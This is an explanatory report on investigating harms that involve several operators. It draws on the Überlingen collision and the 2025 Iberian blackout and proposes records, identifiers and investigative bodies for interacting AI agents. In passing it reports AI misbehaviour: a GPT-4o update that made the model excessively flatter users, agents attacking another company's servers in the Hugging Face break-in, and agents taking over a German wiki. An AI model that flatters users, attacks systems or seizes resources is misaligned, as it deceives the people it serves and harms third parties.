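On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a DHL cargo Boeing 757 over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 69 of them on the Tupolev, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The German accident agency, the BFU, led the investigation because the aircraft came down in Germany, although a Swiss company, Skyguide, was controlling that airspace from Zurich.

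Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, the two units coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic nearby. Both aircraft are at 36,000 feet. |
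| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing descends. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev, which is already descending. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent to the controller, who does not take it in. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
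| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. An appendix to the German report, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, records what each person in the cockpit said, second by second. The first officer pointed out that the system said "climb", and the instructor in the right-hand seat answered that the controller was "guiding us down".

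Either instruction would probably have kept the aircraft apart if nobody had acted on the other. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had followed its TCAS command to climb, the gap would have widened as the Boeing descended. TCAS did not receive the controller's instruction, and the controller's screen did not show TCAS commands. The only link was the Boeing crew's radio report, which came 23 seconds after their TCAS command to descend, while the controller was dealing with a late arrival at another workstation.

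#### Findings on each organisation

The BFU gave two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after receiving a TCAS instruction to climb. The investigators then examined why each had happened.

- **Skyguide** had tolerated for years that one controller worked alone at night while a colleague rested. That night, maintenance had also switched off the main telephone system and part of the collision warning at the controllers' workstations. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.
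- **The Tupolev's operator** used a manual that called controllers' instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision, though another passage prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS. The crew had also had little practice with the system.
- **ICAO**, national authorities and the system's manufacturer had issued rules and guidance on TCAS that were incomplete and partly contradictory.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide received the widest criticism and accepted that its controller training and safety management had not been working properly. The inquiry did not criticize the Boeing's crew, who had followed their TCAS instructions, although their descent was one of the movements that led to the collision. The BFU could acknowledge this without damaging the crew because it wasn't assigning blame.

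*Final Report*, a later review of the German investigation, found some minor ambiguities in the English version of the BFU's report. The BFU had concentrated on how crews should respond to conflicting instructions, so the review also built a more detailed timeline of how the Zurich controllers had dealt with the crews and with neighbouring control centres.

#### What changed

ICAO clarified its rules in November 2003, before the BFU published its report. Pilots must now follow a TCAS command even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. The version of the TCAS software in use in 2002 could reverse its commands during an encounter, but not reliably when both aircraft were descending at almost the same height. A newer version corrects this, and the EU required airliners already in service to have it by December 2015. Skyguide stopped leaving a single controller on duty at night.

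Even a good investigation system can be too slow to prevent the next accident. The lessons of Überlingen were available from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft almost collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The Japanese inquiry into that incident was still unfinished when the Überlingen collision happened 17 months later.

In separate criminal proceedings, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide in 2007. A no-blame inquiry lets investigators finish their work without having to prove anyone's guilt, but it doesn't protect anyone from prosecution.

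### When Europe must investigate a blackout

A European grid involves far more operators than a mid-air collision. *Transmission system operators* run the high-voltage network, distributors run the local ones, and thousands of companies and households own the generating equipment. The transmission operators' association, ENTSO-E, classifies disturbances from 0 to 3. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/1485 and ENTSO-E's classification rules, an expert panel must investigate disturbances at the two highest levels. A blackout, which is level 3, also triggers a separate inquiry by the regional centres that coordinate Europe's grids, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

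The panel's leader must come from a transmission operator that the incident did not affect. The panel must publish a factual report and then a final report with causes and recommendations. The version of the rules that took effect in January 2026 sets a deadline of six months for the factual report and twelve for the final one.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, it was the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by too much voltage.

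Voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so a plant that cut its output also did less to hold the voltage down. A plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power.

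| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power on the grid oscillates twice. Operators in Spain and France calm it by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage. |
| from 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation. |
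| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, removing another 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the system collapses. |

The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW in just over 20 seconds. Each one pushed the voltage up and made the next more likely. Both countries' emergency schemes worked as designed, but their designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, so the schemes cut off customers, which does not lower a high voltage.

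#### Getting the data

The panel had 49 members and a legal mandate, but it had trouble getting records. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E asked the Spanish government for help in a letter titled *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025). The letter reports that Spanish distributors and generating companies were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality. ENTSO-E promised to keep the data confidential and use it only for the investigation.

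Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports that the panel needed five months and about 150 formal requests to collect the data, and could not accurately reconstruct the events until August. The experts received more than 300 gigabytes from transmission operators, distributors and generating companies, according to heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. These difficulties delayed the panel's original schedule, but it still published the factual report on 3 October 2025, before the legal deadline. It published the final report on 20 March 2026.

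Most of the difficulty in collecting data was in Spain. In Portugal and France, the transmission operators collected what the panel needed and passed it on promptly. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) lists 19 companies that supplied data on the Portuguese side, besides the main distributor. A panel can therefore get data from many separate companies, although the Portuguese companies had less to explain, since none of their plants disconnected before the last seconds.

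Some of the missing Spanish data had never been recorded. Almost nobody was recording what household solar panels did. The panel couldn't establish why several plants disconnected before the blackout because the owners all replied that they had no fault records, according to the final report as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). The panel also warned that its list of disconnections may be incomplete, and that many events happened too close together to put in order because not all the data came from accurately synchronised clocks.

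#### Causes and recommendations

The panel found no single root cause. Its diagram of causes, which appears in simplified form in the briefing slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), covers several groups of operators:

- Wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed. The Spanish rules at the time did not ask them to.
- Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, but faced no financial consequences for it.
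- The grid operator had to switch on *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. Only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest.
- Spain let its 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe stops at 420.

The panel used simulations to test parts of this explanation. More reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. More *inertia*, which comes from the heavy rotating machines in conventional power stations, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. The replacement of these machines by solar farms therefore does not explain the blackout by itself.

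The panel's final report makes 22 recommendations, including that plants respond to changes in voltage, that reactors switch on automatically, and that Spain adopt the narrower European voltage range. The panel also wants permanent rules for sharing data, so that the next investigation doesn't begin with legal negotiations. It proposes joint drills in which companies practise delivering standard records within 24 hours of a major event. All the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

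#### Disconnections by many owners

A plant that disconnects at high voltage is protecting its own equipment, so to its owner the system has worked. The panel therefore examined each plant's protection settings as well as their combined effect. Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

Other plants could have obeyed the rules and still made things worse. They had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and the grid was allowed to reach 435, which left almost no margin. According to the panel, a setting could contribute to the blackout either by departing from the requirements or by being "not aligned with system needs".

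Many owners didn't control the switch that disconnected their plants. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American power research institute EPRI, notes that many renewable plants connect to the grid through substations owned by a third party. When the protection equipment at such a substation trips, every plant behind it goes offline, whatever its own settings.

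The panel's simplified diagram groups all these disconnections in a single box, "Cascade of overvoltage disconnections of generators in Spain", much like the box for "at least two sites" in the charging example. The panel did not assign each owner a share of the responsibility, and it left liability to the national authorities. Engineers can tell from the box what to repair, but an owner who wants to know whether its own plant made a difference would need another calculation. That calculation may never be possible for the plants without fault records.

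The panel's most practical recommendation is that grid operators check every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, to find bad settings one plant at a time before the disconnections add up.

#### Who should sit on the panel

Spanish electricity companies objected that Red Eléctrica, the country's transmission operator, had a member on the panel although its own decisions were under investigation. Their association, aelec, also complained that Red Eléctrica had cited confidentiality to withhold its computer model of the grid's state at the time of the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Response to Comments Received for the ‘Public Consultation of proposed ICS Methodology’* (2025) answers that nobody knows the affected grid as well as its operator, and that Red Eléctrica did not conduct the investigation.

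The panel's published membership list partly supports the association. One expert came from Red Eléctrica, but more than half of the members came from energy regulators. Regulators can have conflicts of interest too, and three members came from the Spanish regulator, whose voltage rules were part of the problem. An aviation inquiry would have used Red Eléctrica's expertise but kept its staff out of the analysis.

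EDF, the French electricity company, asked for fines for anyone who refuses to supply data. The association agreed that the duties need enforcement, but its rules cannot impose penalties, which are a matter for national regulators. The rules also bind only the companies that the 2017 regulation covers.

EPRI reviewed the blackout for Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish companies that own power plants, and relied partly on data they supplied. It puts more emphasis than the panel on how the grid was run that morning, including more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage. The funding is a reason for caution about that emphasis. It matters less for EPRI's general advice on investigations, because the rules EPRI recommends would also bind the companies that paid for the review. EPRI wants binding rules on what everyone must record, at what resolution and for how long.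 It also wants investigators to have the power to compel delivery of those records, and penalties for anyone who destroys evidence.

### Inspectors for automated vehicles

Britain already has independent investigators for accidents in the air, on the railways and at sea. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this to roads by providing for inspectors to investigate incidents that involve an authorised automated vehicle. Their purpose is to understand and reduce the risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, take evidence and require people to provide information, and obstructing them is an offence. The Act also lets the government make collecting and sharing data a condition of putting such a vehicle on the road.

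When a Waymo car and a delivery robot collided in West Hollywood, the US crash-reporting order required a report only from Waymo. A British inspector could investigate the same collision because one of the machines was an automated car, and could then ask the robot's operator for its records too. But the robot might have recorded very little, since the Act's conditions apply only to the car.

As of early December 2026, the inspectors don't appear to have started work. The government plans to bring the main scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and the inspectors will have nothing to investigate until it authorises vehicles under the Act. Nobody can yet judge how independent they will be in practice, or whether carmakers will resist handing over software.

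### Conditions for a joint investigation

Four conditions recur in these sectors. The last column applies them to AI agents from different operators that meet on the open internet.

| Condition | Air accidents | European blackouts | UK automated vehicles | AI agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body | Yes | Partly, as the affected grid operator has a seat | Planned | No |
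| Power to compel records | Yes | Weak | Yes, once inspectors start | Only for some authorities and some companies |
| Recorders required in advance | Yes, on airliners | Partly | Yes, for authorised vehicles | Not for most agents |
| Separation from blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The conditions support one another. The Iberian panel assigned no blame, but companies still held back data, so investigators also need the power to compel disclosure. That power is useful only if the data was recorded. Witnesses are more willing to talk when an investigation is separate from blame, and the United States reinforces that separation by banning the use of the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits.

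#### AI agents on the open internet

No independent body appears to be responsible for explaining harm caused by interactions between AI agents. The closest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and security experts that examined major computer intrusions starting in 2022. It could not issue subpoenas, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. In the Hugging Face case, each of the two companies investigated its own side, and their findings could be combined because both were willing to publish.

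The **power to compel records** is split among several authorities. The European Commission can demand information from the providers of the most capable models, as it did from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Police and courts can demand records from others. But these authorities have to know whom to ask. Every airliner can be traced to an owner through its registration, while an agent that runs on its operator's own machine may not be traceable to anyone.

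Whether an agent's actions are recorded depends mostly on its operator. The EU AI Act's logging duty will cover only high-risk systems, which do not include ordinary shopping or coding agents. Model vendors keep logs, but sometimes for only 30 days. The Iberian panel spent five months collecting data, and if an investigation of agents took that long, most such logs would be gone before it had requested them all.

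Reporting is not **separated from blame** either. A company that reports an incident to the Commission's AI Office can be fined by that same office, so even an honest company has a reason to write as little as possible about what its agent did.

Another advantage in aviation is that the location of a crash determines which country leads the investigation. An agent, by contrast, may run on a server in one country for an operator in a second and delete a database in a third. Countries would have to agree beforehand on which of them leads in such cases, perhaps the one where the harm occurred.

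Some AI agents already come under existing rules, because those rules depend on the activity, not the kind of software. If an AI agent controlled a solar farm's output and the farm disconnected during a blackout, the European panel could investigate the agent along with the farm's other equipment. If the same agent ordered spare parts from a supplier's agent and the deal went wrong, the law wouldn't require anyone to investigate both agents.

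## Why most rules stop at the single operator

Lawmakers have explained the purpose of their AI rules at length, but seldom why those rules require each operator to provide information only about its own system. Most explanations come from lawyers and researchers, who infer them from how the laws work. Each explanation partly accounts for this limit, but other laws have already dealt with many of the difficulties they describe.

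### One product, one maker

The EU AI Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as lifts and toys. A manufacturer tests its product, documents it, and fixes faults that appear after sale. This works well when one company controls the design. Nugteren concludes that the drafters had individual systems in mind and assumed that each provider could assess the risks within its own control.

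That is an inference, but it fits the Act's preamble, which says providers must monitor their systems after sale so that they can improve them and correct faults in time. A provider can't improve a competitor's agent, so a duty with this purpose naturally ends at its own product.

Testing before sale has a similar limit. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable risks, but nobody can test an agent against every other agent it might interact with. Nugteren suggests testing types of situation instead, such as conflicting instructions or pressure from a competitor. As companies connect more agents, a provider will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a harmful interaction.

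Article 72 does require providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems, where relevant. But each provider works from its own data, and Nugteren points out that providers have no mechanism for sharing what they find.

Aviation shows that a product-based approach can be combined with an investigation of everyone involved in an accident. Regulators approve one type of aircraft at a time, but after a collision an investigator examines both aircraft and everyone who was directing them. The origins of the AI Act explain why its drafters started with products, but not why they didn't add an investigator.

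### Warnings before explanations

Lawmakers have stated their reasons for incident reporting. In its 2025 consultation notice, the European Commission gave four aims for Article 73: spotting risks sooner, holding companies accountable, responding faster and strengthening public trust in AI. In the United States, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed that developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, his office justified the proposal by saying that the government has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong.

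A full explanation takes much longer than a warning. Versprille (2026) reports in *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision* that the NTSB presented its conclusions almost exactly a year after a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington on 29 January 2025. The final report contained 74 findings, according to an NTSB (2026) statement.

Even a single company examining its own product may struggle to find the cause of a problem. Ezell and colleagues describe an update in April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users excessively. OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. A provider with 15 days and half the logs would have little chance of explaining an interaction between two companies' agents.

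Short deadlines are therefore a good reason to keep the first report simple, but they don't explain why there is no fuller report later. The NIS2 Directive already requires a final report with a probable root cause, and the Code of Practice allows 60 days after an incident is resolved. A joint account could follow the same pattern. It would also serve the Commission's aim of accountability, which a warning can't do if both providers report that their systems worked normally.

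### Compensation without a full explanation

Liability law can assign a loss without explaining everything that led to it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the best-known argument for this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted accident law to minimise the total cost of accidents, of preventing them, and of running the legal system. One way to do this is to charge the loss to the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

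Suppose the three charging companies each draw 40 MW, so any one of them could keep the line from tripping by drawing less. Trips cost the line's customers €90,000 a year. A device that monitors the total load and limits one company's charging would prevent the trips and cost €40,000 a year.

An accurate division of the loss can give each party too little reason to prevent it. If a court divides the loss equally, each company pays €30,000, and none will buy the €40,000 device alone to avoid that. The companies could split the cost of the device, but they would have to find one another and agree. If the court instead charges one company the full €90,000, that company buys the device and the trips stop.

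Scholars offer this justification, but legislators rarely put it in these terms. The preamble to the 2024 Product Liability Directive describes liability without fault as a way to apportion the risks of modern technology fairly. Still, the law often works roughly as Calabresi proposed. Under joint and several liability, for example, a victim can collect full damages from one company while the companies argue over their shares.

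The argument is weaker for new kinds of harm, because a court or legislature can't identify the cheapest cost avoider until it understands how the harm happens. Someone therefore has to investigate some early cases thoroughly, even if later courts can rely on a simple rule.

Sometimes nobody is liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Calabresi's argument can justify leaving an accident unexplained when someone pays for it and has a reason to prevent the next one, but not when nobody pays or has such a reason.

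### Records out of reach

A private operator can ask another for its logs but usually can't compel it to supply them without going to court. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem with prevention, where the company that deployed the agents becomes less able to use the available controls as the agents cross more organisational boundaries.

Trade secrets are one obstacle, because a log can reveal a company's prices, customers and instructions to its agents. Some operators may not even be able to read their own records. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a developer's personal blog, describes a July 2026 change to OpenAI's coding tool Codex. With two of the GPT-5.6 models, the session log records that one agent delegated a task to another, but the instructions are encrypted. If that is right, the operator couldn't explain the delegation to an outside investigator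 without OpenAI's help.

Privacy law restricts how long companies can keep personal data and who they can share it with. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation permits processing that the law requires, so a statutory duty to keep certain logs would remove part of this obstacle, though the duty would have to be proportionate.

National borders slow investigators down more than they stop them. Since August 2026, judicial authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a service provider in another member state to produce electronic evidence, normally within ten days, but only in criminal cases. A party to a civil case outside the United States can ask a US federal court to order a company in the US to hand over documents, though the court can refuse. Both routes require the investigator to know whose records to request.

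These obstacles explain why the law doesn't demand a joint account from one operator, which may be unable to produce it. They explain less well why no public body is assigned to produce one. Authorities routinely handle secret records, and the AI Act already requires those that enforce it to protect confidential information.

### Few documented harms

Legislators may also have done little because they have seen few cases. Nobody in government appears to have given this reason, but it is consistent with the public record. Reid and colleagues found that, as of mid-2026, firms rarely connected their agents to other firms' agents deliberately.

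Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite real cases of systems reacting to one another, but these involve older kinds of program. Besides the Flash Crash and German fuel prices, they mention reports of similar price effects among large online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium. The Hugging Face break-in involved two AI companies, but it was mainly one company's agents attacking the other's servers. There was no loop in which two operators' agents reacted to each other.

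However, a low count is weak evidence that the harms are rare. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning. An interaction harm is especially likely to go unrecognised because someone has to combine both operators' accounts to identify it. If each operator independently noticed and published one in five of its incidents, both accounts would become public in only one case in 25.

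Nugteren cites the International AI Safety Report's warning about an "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for better evidence of a risk could leave society unprepared. But if legislators act early, they might require logs in a format that suits this year's agents and not next year's. Nugteren therefore recommends trying new standards in pilot projects before making them compulsory.

### Should the law require a reconstruction?

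The main benefit of a law requiring a causal account across systems after every serious harm from their interaction would be to reveal patterns that no single operator can see. Suppose 40 retailers have purchasing agents that deal with the same supplier's agent, and each retailer finds two unexplained cancelled orders a year and writes them off as glitches. That makes 80 cancelled orders in total, perhaps all following the same ambiguous message, which would be easy to fix once somebody had compared the orders.

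A general duty could also be fairer to companies that keep good records. If company A logs everything and company B logs almost nothing, an investigator will find A's mistakes and miss B's. A claimant who has to prove fault will also find A easier to sue. Good logs can help A clear itself under the rule from the quail hunters' case, but courts seldom apply that rule. A company may therefore decide that recording less is safer.

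Many companies probably record too little, though not necessarily on purpose. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* says that many organisations list their uses of AI, but far fewer keep records of which agents are running, what credentials they use, and which systems could reconstruct an agent's decisions after an incident. A legal duty would give companies a reason to start keeping these records before something goes wrong.

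The first argument against a duty to trace causes is cost. If an expert reconstruction costs €50,000 and 1,000 small incidents each cause €2,000 of damage, explaining all of them would cost €50 million, or 25 times the damage. Investigating a sample would reveal most of what investigating every incident would. A sensible law would therefore apply only to severe harms, or to small ones that keep recurring.

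Mandatory explanations could also be falsely precise. Nugteren notes that the experts who labelled the original Who&When logs needed over 30 hours and several rounds of discussion, and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain. Those experts had the full logs and faced no legal risk, whereas a company with a deadline and a form with a box for "cause" will be tempted to write something definite. The form should let the company say that it can't tell from the evidence which of two explanations is correct, and should require it to name the missing record that would settle the question.

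Sharing the evidence can itself do harm. To explain the Amazon price spiral, the two sellers would have had to show each other their pricing rules. Competitors who know each other's rules can keep prices high more easily, so competition law restricts such exchanges. The records would have to go to an authority or a neutral expert, who could publish the explanation without revealing the rules.

The last objection is that no firm could meet the duty alone. Nugteren argues similarly that if experts with every log find attribution so hard, providers can't reasonably be expected to diagnose, on their own, failures involving several agents. A law could fine a company for failing to explain another company's system, but the company still wouldn't have the logs it needed.

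Most of these objections are much weaker against a divided duty, which would make each party responsible only for what it could do. Each operator would have to keep its records, identify its agents and hand over evidence on request, and a public body would reconstruct what happened in cases above a threshold. The public body would still be expensive, and confidential data would still leave the company.

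### Reform proposals

The main proposals would each supply part of such an arrangement. None was fully in place for AI agents by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What governments had done |
|---|---|---|
| Name interaction in the Article 73 guidance | European Commission | Published a draft in 2025, but apparently no final version |
| Accept reports from third parties | The Commission's AI Office and EU member states | California accepts reports from the public; the EU accepts complaints about breaches of the AI Act |
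| Build shared audit infrastructure | Platforms and industry groups, or a legislature if it is to be compulsory | Apparently nothing compulsory for agents in general |
| Give agents identifiers | Standards bodies, then vendors and operators | Begun voluntary standards work in the United States |
| Put evidence and disputes in contracts | Companies, perhaps with official templates | The EU requires some such terms between financial firms and their technology suppliers |
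| Create an independent AI investigation body | A legislature | Members of the US Congress had introduced a bill |

#### Changes to EU reporting

Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the Article 73 guidance to state that a system's unexpected behaviour can arise from its interaction with other AI systems, and to cover harm that accumulates over many events. The Commission could add the statement about interaction quickly and easily, without new legislation.

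That sentence alone wouldn't solve the problem at the charging sites, because when each site drew 60 MW, every provider could still say that the line would have tripped even without its controller. The guidance would also have to count a system as a cause if it was a necessary part of a combination that was enough to cause the harm, as in the NESS test. All three providers would then have to file a report. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" seems broad enough to allow this reading, though a company could challenge it in court.

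Officials might then receive several reports about one event, including precautionary ones from companies that had little to do with it. A common reference number would help, but someone would still have to combine the reports. Nugteren proposes separate guidance on when providers should investigate together, the minimum they should share, and what role the AI Office should play when an incident crosses borders.

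It can be hard to determine which authority should lead. According to ComplexDiscovery, enforcement of the AI Act has been split three ways since August 2026. The AI Office, for example, covers general-purpose models and systems built by the same provider as the underlying model, but other systems can fall under national authorities. If agents overseen by different authorities interact and harm someone, each authority may learn only part of what happened.

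The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems, as Nugteren describes them, treat components that jointly serve one high-risk purpose as a single system. This stops a provider from escaping the rules by splitting its product into parts that look harmless. The test doesn't cover separately controlled agents that meet by chance, because they serve no common purpose.

**Reports from third parties** would help detect harms that are easier to see from outside. A biologist noticed the Amazon price spiral, and outside researchers found the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Nugteren wants the AI Office and member states to accept substantiated reports from users, researchers and civil society. Fernández Ashman and colleagues would add confidential channels for whistleblowers.

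Anyone can already complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act. But two systems can cause harm together without either provider breaching the Act, which leaves no grounds for a complaint. A new channel should accept reports of harm as well as breaches.

Critics could reasonably expect a flood of weak reports and some malicious ones from competitors. Outsiders also lack the logs to prove what they suspect. Requiring some evidence, such as saved prices or screenshots, would filter out many bad reports. The authority could then request the operators' records.

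#### Logs and identifiers

Srinivasan (2026) would require a log of every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Courts could use these logs to decide whether several developers were responsible for the same harm. Reid and colleagues describe a shared audit infrastructure that would be broader, but they offer it as a control for organisations to consider and make no policy recommendations.

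The US stock market's consolidated audit trail had an initial 2025 budget of about $248 million, or about $1.60 per million events, excluding what brokers spend on reporting. A log of agents' handoffs could likewise be cheap per entry but expensive in total. Messages between agents can also be much longer than stock orders and contain more personal data, so it would be safer for each operator to keep its own segment of the log than to put everything in one database.

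**Agent identifiers** would make any such log more useful. Srinivasan wants a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. An investigator would also need a link to the operator, just as someone investigating a car accident needs the number plate as well as the manufacturer's badge. Nugteren suggests that the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI develop the identifiers, along with rules for logging between providers. In the United States, the standards agency NIST began work on AI agent identity in early 2026, but its standards would be voluntary.

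A malicious operator wouldn't register its agent, or would use a stolen identity. Websites could refuse agents without a valid identifier, but this would also shut out people with good reasons for anonymity and give a lot of power to whoever issued the identifiers. A fixed identifier could let companies track an agent's user from site to site. One answer is to use a coded number that only an authorised body can link to a name, as the stock market's audit trail does for customers.

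#### Contract terms

Companies that expect their agents to deal with each other could agree on most of this themselves. A contract between a buyer and a supplier might set:

- how long both sides keep their logs, and how accurate their clocks must be
- an identifier that both record with every message
- a duty to preserve evidence as soon as either side reports a problem
- a neutral expert who may examine or rerun both agents
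- how to divide a loss if the expert can't establish the cause.

The last term could save the most money. If the two sides agree to split unexplained losses equally, they can skip the reconstruction when the amount is small.

Nugteren notes that the AI Act gives companies no framework for specifying such requirements before they buy an agent, and proposes that the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, write templates. Governments can also make contract terms compulsory. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers must require the supplier to help when its service is involved in an incident. For important services, the contract must also give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

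Contracts don't cover strangers, such as an injured bystander or an unknown operator whose agent arrives from the open internet. A small company may also have to accept whatever terms a large platform offers, including a clause that keeps the expert's findings secret. A law could make such clauses invalid against regulators and courts.

#### An investigation body

An independent body could reconstruct the most serious cases if it had the right powers. Nugteren makes a more modest proposal, that the EU's AI Office include specialists in multi-agent systems and cooperate more closely with competition authorities and sector regulators. This would be quicker to set up than a new agency, but the specialists would work for an office that can fine the companies they question.

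A bipartisan US bill from November 2026 would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Without the power to demand records, the board would have the same weakness as the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Trump administration disbanded.

Other American proposals mostly deal with one developer at a time:

- The Secure AI Development Act, in the text from Senator Warner's office (2026), would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but as part of a section on testing advanced models before their release. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker, records its introduction on 21 July and listed no cosponsors in August.
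- A discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) would have licensed auditors review whether a developer of advanced models follows the rules and manages its risks adequately.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced days after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack, would require developers to be able to shut down a model immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

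Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Interest in regulation is growing, at least among Democrats. On 20 November, senators were debating how to establish AI safeguards quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In early December, House Democrats signalled they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive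 tone on AI, regulation* (2026).

A new body would need scarce experts and might duplicate the work of agencies that already investigate aircraft or power grids. It could avoid much of this by taking only severe cases that no existing investigator covers.

Even a respected investigator depends on others to act on its findings. The NTSB made 50 safety recommendations after the Washington collision. Congress considered legislation to implement them, but the NTSB said lawmakers had left for their August 2026 recess without acting on a final bill, more than 18 months after the collision.
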